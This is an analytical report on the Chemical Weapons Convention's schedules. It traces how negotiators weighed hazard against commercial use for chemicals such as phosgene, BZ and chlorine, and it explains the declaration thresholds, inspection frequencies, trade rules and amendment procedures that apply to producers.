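The draft had the same footnote for two neighbouring families, in which a chlorine atom or a sulphur group replaces the alcohol group. The treaty exempts no members of either family. The dimethyl and diethyl versions of both remain on Schedule 2, and the OPCW brochure lists all four among the most traded chemicals, with the chlorine compounds listed as salts. A general worry about commercial production was evidently not enough for an exemption. The negotiators may have thought the alcohols had much larger markets, or that the other compounds were more hazardous, but the drafts do not show which.

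The insecticide fonofos is the named exemption from dimethyl methylphosphonate's family. The evidence that it was exempted because of its commercial use is weaker, though that is the obvious explanation. The August 1989 entry for the family contained no exemption, and its footnote said only that the group's exact limits needed further discussion, without mentioning production.

An exemption also goes further than the 1989 suggestion of moving chemicals to Schedule 3, because the two exempt amino alcohols are on no schedule. The commercial criterion can explain their absence from Schedule 2 but not from Schedule 3.

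## How hazard and commerce are weighed in difficult cases

A government deciding where a chemical belongs has several hazard tests and one criterion on lawful use, but no rule for combining them. In the OPCW's text of the Annex, the criteria simply "shall be taken into account". Sarin is easy to place because it is extremely dangerous and has almost no lawful use. A poison gas that factories also need as a raw material is harder to place, because its hazard points to Schedule 1 and its commercial use to Schedule 3.

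### Three readings

There are at least three ways to read the guidelines:

- Under a checklist, a chemical belongs on a schedule if it meets that schedule's criteria.
- Under a weighted sum, each criterion counts for or against a schedule and governments judge the total, so a severe hazard can outweigh a large market.
- Under a commercial veto, hazard makes a chemical a candidate for a schedule, but large-scale lawful use keeps it off the stricter ones, however dangerous it is.

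A workable checklist for Schedule 1 must require a chemical to meet at least one hazard criterion and also the commercial criterion. If it required every criterion, governments could never list a newly invented nerve agent, which would most obviously belong on Schedule 1, because it has no military history. If any single criterion were enough, a harmless compound that nobody has found a use for would qualify because it has "little or no use".

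The negotiators tried wording close to two of these checklists. In February 1989, the Conference on Disarmament's draft criteria for Schedule 1 applied "singly or in combination", so meeting one could be enough. By August 1991, the draft had "or" between weapon history and other kinds of high risk, and an "and", still in square brackets, apparently joined both to the criterion of little or no use. For Schedule 3, the draft required large commercial production "and" a hazard, which matches the moderate checklist almost word for word.

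The final text has no such words between the main criteria. Whatever the reason for removing them, their absence gives governments more freedom than a checklist would.

### The lists came before the rules

Delegations were still disputing the guidelines in the last summer of the talks. Twelve of them, including China, India, Iran and Mexico, submitted a joint paper on the guidelines on 4 June 1992, according to the Conference on Disarmament's records. Three weeks later the committee's chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, explained his draft treaty in the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He wrote that delegations agreed on the concept of the Annex but not on the position of some chemicals or on some points in the guidelines.

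He filled these gaps himself, aiming for "overall balance" and a treaty that could adapt to future needs. He did not name the chemicals in his list of open issues. The ethanolamines, a group that includes triethanolamine, may have been among them, since Iran submitted a paper about the group on 4 August, six days before the chairman's next draft.

Many of the placements are older than the guidelines that are supposed to justify them. Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and the nitrogen mustard HN2 were already on their present schedules in the provisional lists of February 1989, three years before governments finished the guidelines. The negotiators cannot have derived those placements from the final wording, so the cases below can show which reading of it best describes their choices, but not which rule they consciously followed.

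Delegates also disagreed about whether the guidelines alone should determine the lists. According to a footnote in the Conference on Disarmament's August 1991 draft, the final lists would depend on the guidelines and also on the inspection rules for industry, the reporting thresholds and "actual production levels of certain chemicals". At least one delegation objected that only the criteria in the guidelines should count, which suggests that other considerations were already influencing the lists.

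### Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide

Phosgene has a long military record, but manufacturers also need it for many ordinary products. Thränert and Tucker (2007) write in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* that German forces introduced it in December 1915, and that it is 18 times more toxic than chlorine and harder to detect. Egypt used phosgene and mustard against royalist rebels in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s.

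The table applies each of the criteria to it.

| Criterion | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon history | Met | No test | Met |
| Toxicity and other properties | Met | Met | Met |
| Structure | Not met, because phosgene is a small molecule unlike the nerve agents and mustards | No test | No test |
| Role as a precursor | Not at issue, because phosgene is there as a toxic chemical | Not at issue | Not at issue |
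| Commercial criterion | Not met, because phosgene has wide lawful use | Not met, because industry makes it in large quantities | Met |

Phosgene could go on any of the three schedules on hazard alone, and its use in two wars would make Schedule 1 the natural choice. Only its commercial use keeps it off Schedules 1 and 2. A commercial veto and the moderate checklist both explain this. A weighted sum can too, if it gives industrial production more weight than a proven record as a weapon.

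The February 1989 draft shows how much commercial use counted. One of its criteria for Schedule 1 was that states had stockpiled a chemical as a weapon, and meeting a single criterion could be enough. Phosgene would surely have met that one, yet the draft put it on the provisional Schedule 3, whose heading then referred to chemicals "produced in large commercial quantities".

That draft grouped phosgene with hydrogen cyanide, cyanogen chloride and chloropicrin as "dual purpose agents". In an informal paper in March 1987, three experts from Brazil, East Germany and the Netherlands had suggested Schedule 3 reporting thresholds of 50 or 500 tonnes a year for the four agents, but only 5 or 50 tonnes for precursors. If hazard were the only criterion, the agents should have had the lower thresholds, since they need no further chemistry to be used as weapons. The experts presumably also considered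 the scale of industrial use.

Hydrogen cyanide is a weaker test case than phosgene because its place on Schedule 3 fits all three readings. Industry uses it in large quantities, and French forces tried it as a weapon in the First World War. But its vapour is lighter than air and disperses quickly outdoors, so it meets the "other properties" part of the toxicity test less well. Its listing could reflect its large market, its mediocre record as a weapon, or both.

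### HN2 and BZ

HN2 is one of the nitrogen mustards, blister agents that are also used to treat cancer. Despite this use, HN2 was in Schedule 1 in the February 1989 draft and has remained there.

A commercial veto is consistent with this only if it depends on volume and not on how valuable the use is.

The negotiators had another way to protect the medicine. The Conference on Disarmament's February 1989 draft already let states make Schedule 1 chemicals for "research, medical or protective purposes". A working paper attached to the draft would have allowed approved plants to make more than 100 grams a year of such a chemical for pharmaceutical purposes, under international inspection. An exception within Schedule 1 could therefore keep the drug available without moving HN2 to a lighter schedule.

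BZ, an incapacitating agent once in the US stockpile, also had a lawful use. It was still on Schedule 1 in August 1991 but later moved off it. BZ closely matched one of the 1989 criteria, which covered chemicals that mainly cause temporary incapacitation and have physical properties suited to a weapon.

In a footnote to the August 1991 draft, at least one delegation argued for moving BZ to Schedule 2 "because of its production (as an intermediate in captive use)" for permitted purposes. This means that some company was making BZ only to turn it into something else in its own plant. The footnote gives neither the end product nor the tonnage. BZ is on Schedule 2 in the final treaty, so the argument may have succeeded, though the drafts do not confirm that it was decisive.

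If it was, BZ and HN2 were probably treated differently because they had different kinds of use. Schedule 1 had exceptions for research, medicine and protection, but not for ordinary manufacturing. Doctors could still use HN2 if it stayed there, but leaving BZ there might have shut down a lawful industrial process, even one that used only a little of it.

A competing explanation is that some governments may have considered BZ, which is designed to disable people, less dangerous than agents designed to kill. The final guidelines give little support to that view, because they treat "lethal or incapacitating toxicity" alike. BZ also meets Schedule 1's weapon-history test. If the guidelines were applied as a checklist, BZ would have to be excluded from Schedule 1 on commercial grounds, and nobody appears to have published the production figures that would show whether it had more than "little"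 use.

BZ's move to Schedule 2 also gave a reason to change the guidelines. Two of its precursors were on Schedule 2 in both drafts and are still there. Under the August 1991 guidelines, Schedule 2 could include precursors only of Schedule 1 chemicals, so BZ's precursors would no longer have qualified once it left Schedule 1. The final guideline also admits precursors of the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2. It seems to have been changed to fit the list, though there may have been other reasons.

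### PFIB and amiton

PFIB, or perfluoroisobutene, is a toxic gas that forms as an unwanted by-product of making certain fluorine-based plastics. By August 1991 the negotiators had added it, in brackets, to the part of Schedule 2 for toxic chemicals. A footnote called for more thought about "the whole question" of by-products that pose a risk to the treaty.

By-products are hard to judge under the commercial criteria. PFIB has little or no use of its own, which fits Schedule 1, but a plastics factory unavoidably makes some. The guidelines do not specify whether this counts as production "in commercial quantities" when the factory incinerates the gas rather than selling it.

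The drafters may have had a good practical reason to keep PFIB off Schedule 1. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for a few narrow purposes, and plastics manufacturing is not among them, so a listing there could have put ordinary factories in breach of the treaty. The drafters would then have been protecting the market for the plastics, which none of the criteria mentions. This is an inference, because the drafts contain no reason for the placement. The drafters may also have chosen Schedule 2 simply because PFIB had no known history as a weapon.

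Amiton is a former pesticide and a close chemical relative of the nerve agent VX. It failed commercially long ago, so it too has little or no lawful use. Amiton is on Schedule 2, but under the moderate checklist there is a good case for putting it on Schedule 1, because it could pass both the structural and commercial tests.

A checklist is useful only if two people working through it usually get the same answer, and the hazard tests are worded too loosely for that. Someone defending the checklist could reply that amiton's properties are not "comparable" enough to those of VX, or that PFIB's toxicity only "could" enable its use as a weapon and not "would", but a similar reply is possible for almost any chemical on Schedule 2.

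The August 1991 draft suggests that commerce played little part in either placement. Its guideline for toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 had no production criterion. The only criterion was whether a chemical was "deemed to pose a significant risk", so delegates following the guideline would have placed both chemicals by hazard alone.

The placements of PFIB and amiton help to show whether commercial use works as a veto or as one factor in a weighted sum. In a weighted sum, the lack of a market should favour a stricter schedule, because stricter rules would cost industry almost nothing. Under a veto, a market can keep a chemical out of a stricter schedule, but the lack of a market is not a reason to put it there. The two placements fit the veto slightly better, although a weighted sum could also produce them if governments judged the hazard to be moderate.

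### Pinacolyl alcohol

Pinacolyl alcohol is a precursor of the nerve agent soman. In February 1989, negotiators marked it "to be discussed further" under both Schedule 1 and Schedule 2. They had made no visible progress by August 1991, when the chemical appeared in brackets on both lists, each time with a footnote recording the view that it belonged on the other.

Neither footnote gives a reason, but the draft guidelines suggest what the argument was about. Pinacolyl alcohol would have gone on Schedule 1 under a test for precursors used in the final stage of making an agent. That test was in brackets because delegates had not yet agreed that Schedule 1 should have it. The final version adds "single" to the phrase "final technological stage", perhaps to narrow the test.

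The negotiators kept other precursors on Schedule 1 to a minimum too. The August 1991 draft had a bracketed entry for a family of chlorine compounds related to sarin and soman. At least one delegation thought the family belonged on Schedule 2, where a broader entry already covered it. The OPCW's poster of scheduled chemicals shows that Schedule 1 of the final treaty names only two members of the family, chlorosarin and chlorosoman. Pinacolyl alcohol may have ended up on Schedule 2 for the same reason, regardless of its market.

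The effect of commerce is clearer when pinacolyl alcohol is compared with isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. The full chemical names of soman and sarin contain "pinacolyl" and "isopropyl" respectively, because each alcohol corresponds to one part of the agent's molecule. The two alcohols therefore play much the same role as precursors, but only pinacolyl alcohol is scheduled. Market size can explain this difference more easily than the hazard tests can.

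### Chlorine

Chlorine meets the criteria for Schedule 3 at least as well as many chemicals listed there. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and its toxicity and other properties clearly meet the standard that they "might" enable such use. The Schedule 3 guideline also allows for large-scale production. If the criteria were a checklist, chlorine should be on the schedule, and a weighted sum would give the same result because none of the criteria count against it.

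Under the text of the guidelines, a large market can keep a chemical off Schedules 1 and 2, but there is no upper limit on production for listing in Schedule 3, so even commercial use does not explain the omission.

#### The case for listing it

Chlorine has also been used as a weapon this century. Thränert and Tucker describe how, in January 2007, Iraqi insurgents began using truck bombs carrying tanks of liquid chlorine, which injured and terrorised scores of civilians. Chlorine attacks in Syria followed in the next decade. Few of the chemicals on Schedule 3 have been used so recently, and a list meant to reflect risk looks out of date without chlorine.

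Listing chlorine would also bring it into the routine reporting system. The treaty requires declarations from some plants that make unlisted chemicals, but only those in the category that the US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* call "Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals". Chlorine contains no carbon, so it is not organic and falls outside that category. If states had to report chlorine exports and imports, the OPCW could compare the two sets of figures and ask about gaps.

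There is also a political argument for listing chlorine. As long as some governments treat the schedules as the real definition of a chemical weapon, leaving chlorine off them gives those governments an excuse to play down its use as a weapon.

#### The case against listing it

Heydenrych points out in the 2025 article *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that the ban already applies to chlorine, and the OPCW's investigators did not need chlorine to be listed to reach their findings on Kafr Zeita. Adding chlorine to the schedule to satisfy governments that misread it could reinforce their mistake by implying that chlorine attacks had been lawful until then.

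The quantities of chlorine are a more serious obstacle. The Trench reported in 2018 that the world produces 55 million tonnes a year. At that rate, factories take about a minute and a half to make as much chlorine as German forces released at Ypres. The attack on Kafr Zeita involved a single cylinder, and no system based on annual tonnages could detect a loss that small, because ordinary measurement errors would be far larger.

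Heydenrych reports that about 70 per cent of import and export data already cannot be verified. Adding one of the world's most widely traded industrial chemicals to the schedules would give the OPCW many more discrepancies to investigate, almost all of them innocent.

Inspecting chlorine plants would also take time away from sites that may matter more. Inspectors would learn little at a chlorine plant, because they already know what it makes. Thränert and Tucker wanted the OPCW to visit more of the flexible, multipurpose plants that make unlisted chemicals but could switch to making weapons agents.

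Declarations also depend on the honesty of the government that submits them. In Syria, the government that would have submitted them also dropped the cylinder from a helicopter. The Iraqi bombers were insurgents, and better security at chlorine stores would probably have done more to stop them than annual declarations to The Hague.

The objection that listing chlorine in Schedule 3 would affect too many sites is weaker now than it was during the negotiations. Under the February 1989 draft, Schedule 3 reporting would have applied to any facility that "produced, processed, consumed or transferred" more than a set amount, provisionally 30 tonnes a year. A chlorine listing could then have affected large waterworks and paper mills as well as chlorine producers. The final threshold applies to production, so a listing today would involve far fewer sites than it could have under the draft.

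The case against listing chlorine is still stronger. The reports would be unlikely to reveal an attack in preparation, and the legal ban does not depend on them. The main benefit of listing would be better trade data, which governments could collect without it.

### Which reading fits best

| Chemical | Hazard | Lawful use | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | Choking agent, used in the First World War and in Yemen | Large-scale industry | Schedule 3 |
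| Hydrogen cyanide | Fast-acting poison that disperses quickly outdoors | Large-scale industry | Schedule 3 |
| HN2 | Blister agent | Cancer treatment, in small quantities | Schedule 1 |
| BZ | Incapacitating agent, once in the US stockpile | Intermediate made and consumed in the same plant, quantity unclear | Schedule 2, after standing on Schedule 1 in the drafts |
| PFIB | Toxic gas with no known weapon history | Almost none, but a by-product of plastics manufacturing | Schedule 2 |
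| Amiton | Nerve agent related to VX | Former pesticide | Schedule 2 |
| Pinacolyl alcohol | Precursor of soman | Apparently small | Schedule 2, after negotiators considered both Schedules 1 and 2 |
| Chlorine | Choking agent, used in the First World War, Iraq and Syria | About 55 million tonnes a year | None |

The weighted sum is the best account of what the treaty permits, because governments must consider all the criteria and the final text gives none of them priority. But it doesn't explain the negotiators' decisions well. The treaty sets no weights, so anyone can choose weights afterwards that produce every placement in the table.

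The commercial veto hypothesis is easier to refute, but the table mostly supports it. None of the chemicals with a large market is on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2, including phosgene, which meets hazard criteria for both. The reason seems to have been practical. In the Conference on Disarmament's explanatory note, the chairman wrote that industrial inspections had to balance confidence in the treaty against simple administration and "non-interference with perfectly legitimate activities in chemical industry". Putting phosgene on Schedule 1 would have failed to strike that balance, however dangerous the gas was.

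The veto is weaker at the boundary between Schedules 2 and 3. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2 despite its considerable market. Its closeness to mustard agent may have outweighed its commercial use, as in a weighted sum. The negotiators could weigh hazard against commerce there because a Schedule 2 listing subjects a plant to inspection but does not close it.

The absence of chlorine and isopropyl alcohol from the schedules suggests that widespread commercial use can keep a chemical off Schedule 3 too, although the guidelines do not provide for this. Both are so common that reporting them would create a lot of paperwork while giving little warning of weapons production. The Convention requires governments to take its criteria into account when they consider a chemical, but does not oblige them to list every chemical that qualifies.

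## What each schedule requires of producers

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the duties that come with each schedule. The table gives the yearly quantities at which the main duties begin.

| Chemical | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Activities that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | None, apart from an exemption for small laboratories | None | Production |
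| BZ, on Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg | Production, processing and consumption |
| Other toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Production, processing and consumption |
| Precursors on Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Production, processing and consumption |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Production |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Production |
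| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total at one site | 200 tonnes in total at one site | Production |

### Schedule 1

A Schedule 1 listing rules out ordinary commerce in a chemical. States may make, acquire, keep or use it only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state may hold no more than one tonne at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year from production, imports and old weapon stocks combined. Each limit covers all Schedule 1 chemicals together, so a state holding 600 kilograms of one may hold only 400 kilograms of all the others.

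The main production site is the "single small-scale facility", and each state may have only one. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production line may not be set up to run continuously. Equipment limits are useful because an inspector can measure a vessel during a visit, whereas checking a year's output takes records and instruments.

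The treaty also has smaller allowances for work elsewhere:

- one other facility in the country may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes;
- any number of approved facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes;
- laboratories may each make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, without declarations or routine inspections.

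The 100-gram exemption does not cover protective work. A defence laboratory that wants five grams of sarin to test a mask filter has to make it at a declared site, while a university could make the same amount for medical research without notifying the OPCW. The drafters presumably worried more about military laboratories than about hospitals.

A government must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work starts there, and include diagrams and a list of equipment. Every year it reports what the facility made and used, and at least 90 days before the new year it reports what the facility plans to make. Inspectors may visit any declared facility, however little it produces, and may monitor it with on-site instruments. Twenty-four states declared plans for such facilities for 2026, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and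 2025* (2026).

### Schedules 2 and 3

Companies that make Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals mainly have to file declarations and accept inspections, and Schedule 2 requires more of both. Neither schedule limits how much a company may make.

The Schedule 2 rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention apply to customers as well as producers, because processing and consumption count towards the thresholds. An ink factory that uses two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must declare it even though it makes none, but a shampoo factory that uses 1,000 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, does not have to.

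Each Schedule 2 declaration threshold is a tenth of the matching inspection threshold, as the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) explains. Sites between the two thresholds must submit declarations but receive no routine inspections. A site can remain subject to these requirements after its activity falls, because the rules cover the previous three calendar years as well as plans for the next one.

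Schedule 2 sites must declare the total amount and purpose of each chemical they handle, so Kenyon's description of plants reporting only in wide ranges fits Schedule 3 but not Schedule 2. One Schedule 3 range in the Chemical Weapons Convention runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a plant could lose several thousand tonnes without its declaration changing.

The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, which can last 96 hours. Inspectors have access to records and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The OPCW decides how often to return by judging the risk at each site, based on factors such as how toxic the chemicals are, how much of them the site stores and how easily someone could convert the plant to make weapons.

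Schedule 3 inspections come with 120 hours' notice and last up to 24 hours. Inspectors see the records only if the host government agrees that this would help. A computer program chooses the sites at random, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each one. The 200-tonne threshold for inspection applies to the combined output of all plants on a site that each make more than 30 tonnes, so a site with three plants making 80 tonnes each would qualify.

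Governments also declare national totals for every chemical on Schedules 2 and 3. The UK government's *CWC aggregate national data declarations* asks companies for these data whatever the volume. This should reveal some production that a company has divided among small plants, although it does not open those plants to inspection. National totals for Schedule 3 can be so large that OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) lets governments report them in thousands of tonnes.

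### Mixtures

Many scheduled chemicals reach customers diluted in other products. Plants generally do not have to declare a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical unless the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it would pose a risk to the treaty.

Concentration alone would be a poor test, because a tanker carrying 20 tonnes of a five per cent solution holds a tonne of the chemical, more than several drums of the pure liquid. The amount matters less, though, if the chemical is hard to separate out. The treaty leaves the percentages to guidelines approved by the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's full membership. The Schedule 1 rules have no exemption for mixtures.

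### Sales across borders

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were the four states outside the Convention in September 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference.

States Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the Convention. Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals between States Parties must be for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days in advance, except for tiny medical consignments of the toxin saxitoxin.

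Companies may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to states outside the treaty if the buyer's government provides an end-use certificate. In it, the government names the end users, lists the quantities and uses, and promises that the chemicals will serve only permitted purposes and will not go to anyone else. Egypt has not joined the treaty, so an Egyptian shampoo maker needs a certificate from Cairo to buy triethanolamine from Germany. An Egyptian ink maker cannot buy thiodiglycol there at all, because it is in Schedule 2. OPCW inspectors have no right to check in a state that has not joined, so the reliability of the promise depends on the government that signs it.

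The OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025) lists seven States Parties that exported four Schedule 3 chemicals to three states outside the treaty. States Parties traded about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals with each other in 2023. Importing and exporting states' records often disagree, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold. States had tried to reduce this problem in 2008 by agreeing that "import" means a chemical's physical movement into a country, according to a chapter published by the World Trade Organization (WTO).

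### Plants making unscheduled chemicals

Chemical plants can have duties even if nothing they make is on a schedule. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to list large sites that synthesise "discrete organic chemicals" (roughly, individual carbon compounds) because these plants are versatile, according to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016).

The declaration threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and sulphur mustard contains sulphur, so inspectors are more interested in plants that already handle these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt, including many oil refineries.

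This duty also applies to some chemicals that the negotiators kept off the schedules. A plant that makes 5,000 tonnes a year of isopropyl alcohol, or of either amino alcohol exempted from Schedule 2, must still appear on its government's list. But the list gives only approximate total production, so the OPCW may not learn which chemical the plant makes.

### Three invented plants

Suppose three companies operate in the same State Party. Each year, Alder makes two kilograms of HN2 for cancer treatment, Birch makes 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol for ink, and Cedar makes 5,000 tonnes of triethanolamine for detergents.

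Alder makes a Schedule 1 chemical, so it needs its government's approval. The government must describe the plant to the OPCW before it opens and report its output and plans every year. Inspectors can visit even though a year's production would fit in a shopping bag. If Alder made only 80 grams a year, it could operate as an undeclared laboratory. If it made 12 kilograms, it would have to move the work to the country's single small-scale facility.

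Birch exceeds both Schedule 2 thresholds for precursors. It must declare the exact amount of thiodiglycol it makes and where the product goes, and it should receive its first inspection within a year of first declaring production. If output fell to six tonnes, Birch would still be open to inspection until the 15-tonne year was more than three years old. It cannot export thiodiglycol to Egypt or Israel.

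Cedar exceeds both Schedule 3 thresholds, so it reports a production range and its site enters the random draw for inspection. If it made 150 tonnes, it would still have to make a declaration but would face no routine inspections. At 20 tonnes it would not have to make a plant declaration, though its output would still count towards the national total.

### Quantity works in two directions

Cedar makes 2.5 million times as much as Alder by weight but faces much lighter rules, because under the commercial criterion, chemicals lawfully produced on a large scale tend to go on a lighter schedule. Each company would still face more duties if it made more of its own chemical.

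The two effects are consistent because total production across an industry indicates how much lawful business strict controls would disrupt, while the quantity at one plant indicates how much someone could divert from it. A chemical can therefore be too widely used to restrict and still deserve more attention at sites that handle a lot of it.

A company cannot qualify for lighter rules by producing more. If Birch expanded to 500 tonnes, it would remain under the Schedule 2 rules unless governments moved thiodiglycol to another schedule. The thresholds apply to a plant's output each year, but a chemical stays in its schedule until governments decide to move it.

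The arrangement is less convincing within Schedule 3, where precursors such as triethanolamine and weapon agents such as phosgene have the same thresholds. A plant could make 190 tonnes of phosgene a year, more than the weight of chlorine released at Ypres, and remain below the inspection threshold. It would have to declare the production, and another state could request a challenge inspection, but as of October 2025 no state had ever requested one. A lower inspection threshold for the toxic chemicals on Schedule 3 would have been sensible.

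### Who gets inspected

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. The table gives the OPCW's figures by category, with the average length calculated from its totals. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

| Category | Declarable sites | Open to inspection | Inspections | Share inspected | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
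| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

At these rates, inspectors would visit an inspectable Schedule 2 site every five or six years and a Schedule 3 site about every 37 years. Half the declarable Schedule 2 sites are below the inspection threshold, compared with only 26 of the 400 Schedule 3 sites.

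None of the 2024 inspections recorded an "uncertainty", but 11 raised issues that needed more attention and 108 led to requests for fuller declarations. Mistakes in declarations also led inspectors to visit three sites that did not qualify for inspection. The system depends heavily on declarations, which are often late. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 states had declared their activities for 2025, down from 76 at the same point a year earlier.

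#### Which plants to visit

Thränert and Tucker criticize how the OPCW divides its inspections and call for more visits to versatile plants outside the schedules. These plants now receive most of the visits, but there are so many that few are inspected in any year.

Moving inspections from Schedule 2 to unscheduled plants would not help much. Ten fewer Schedule 2 inspections would free enough inspector time for about 22 at unscheduled plants. This would raise the share of unscheduled plants inspected from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent but lower the Schedule 2 share from 18 to 14 per cent. That looks like a bad trade unless the OPCW can identify the riskiest unscheduled plants in advance. In 2024, States Parties discussed the risk-based method for choosing Schedule 2 sites and the performance of the selection system for unscheduled plants.

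Some sites make chemicals in more than one category. To make duplicate visits less likely, the OPCW has since 2014 used a selection method that treats a site inspected under one set of rules as already inspected under the others.

#### Which countries to visit

The treaty also limits how many inspections each state can receive in a year. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants combined, the limit is three plus five per cent of the state's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 sites can therefore receive eight inspections a year, or one for every 12 or 13 sites. A state with 1,000 sites can receive only 20, or one for every 50.

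The limit on inspections per country gives plants in the largest chemical industries the lowest maximum chance of inspection. The defence is that the treaty calls for an equitable geographical spread, and without a limit a few countries could take up most of the inspectors' time. Countries with large industries still receive many inspections. India's National Authority lists 22 in 2023, about a ninth of the world total. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

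#### How many visits to make

Governments have argued more openly about the total number of inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 a year during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the number has not fully recovered. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its budget decision.

India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), a statement to the organisation's annual conference, objects to the lower figure for 2026 and argues that 241 would restore normal practice and should not count as an increase. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports a return to 241.

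Money is the main constraint on inspections. India welcomed a budget with no nominal growth while asking for more inspections, and suggested paying for them with administrative savings and money left over from 2024. The OPCW has tried to get more from each trip by visiting two or more sites in succession, which it did 54 times in 2024. Its 2027 budget was preliminary, and CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists a decision on a new draft in October 2026, so the planned number of inspections, 241, may change.

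## How a chemical is added or moved

A chemical's schedule determines what its producers must do, so governments need a way to revise the lists when a new agent appears or a market changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments* sets out two procedures. The harder one, formal amendment, requires a special conference, which at least a third of the States Parties (currently 65 of 193) must support within 30 days of receiving the proposal. At the conference, a majority of all States Parties must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. The U.S. government points out that a state can therefore block an amendment in two ways, by voting no or by voting yes and never ratifying.

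All changes to the Annex on Chemicals go through the other procedure, which the U.S. government calls "simplified" because it requires neither unanimity nor ratification. The guidelines are in the same Annex as the schedules, so governments could use this procedure to define "large commercial quantities" numerically. The declaration and inspection thresholds are in the Annex on Implementation and Verification (the Verification Annex), where the simplified procedure applies only to administrative or technical changes. A state that opposed a lower inspection threshold for phosgene could argue that the change was neither administrative nor technical.

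### The simplified procedure

1. A State Party sends the proposed text and supporting information to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. Companies cannot make proposals, and neither can the staff.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate how the change would affect the treaty and its implementation. The U.S. government describes this as an analysis of impact that neither approves nor recommends anything.
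3. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
4. States Parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
5. If any state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. Adoption takes two-thirds of the states present and voting.
6. An approved change binds every State Party, including any that voted against it, 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. The Council can recommend a different period, or the Conference can decide on one.

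The Director-General's 60-day evaluation period falls within the Council's 90 days, so an uncontested change takes at most about 360 days. A single objection can delay a proposal until the Conference meets, but cannot defeat it. A state can also object when the Council recommends rejection, which forces a vote on a proposal that would otherwise fail.

### The options in the 1989 draft

The Conference on Disarmament's draft of February 1989 had a page on revising the lists, with several of the main choices still in brackets.

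| Question | 1989 draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a change? | A State Party; the OPCW's staff might also report information that called for one | A State Party |
| How do states decide? | By majority vote, by consensus, or by silence for 60 days, with a review by the Conference if a state objected | By silence for 90 days, with a two-thirds vote if a state objects |
| What happens in urgent cases? | Five states could call a special meeting | Article XV has no urgent procedure |
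| How long does a decision take? | 60 days | About 180 days, or longer if a state objects |
| When does the change take effect? | After 30 days | After 180 days, unless governments set another period |

The final procedure combines two of the draft's options: a change is approved if no state objects, and states vote on it if any does. Requiring consensus would have let a government that secretly held a new agent block its listing. A simple majority would have made it easier for one group of states to impose controls on another group's industry.

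The draft's time limits would have allowed a change in about three months. Slower entry into force makes sense for a chemical that companies already trade, because they need time to arrange licences and declarations, but less sense for a nerve agent that nobody sells. Keeping the draft's option of an urgent meeting would have been useful in such cases.

### Saxitoxin

Saxitoxin is a poison made by certain marine plankton. It builds up in shellfish and can kill people who eat them. It is on Schedule 1, and OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014) notes that the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention also covers it. But laboratories need small amounts of saxitoxin to calibrate the tests that show whether shellfish are safe.

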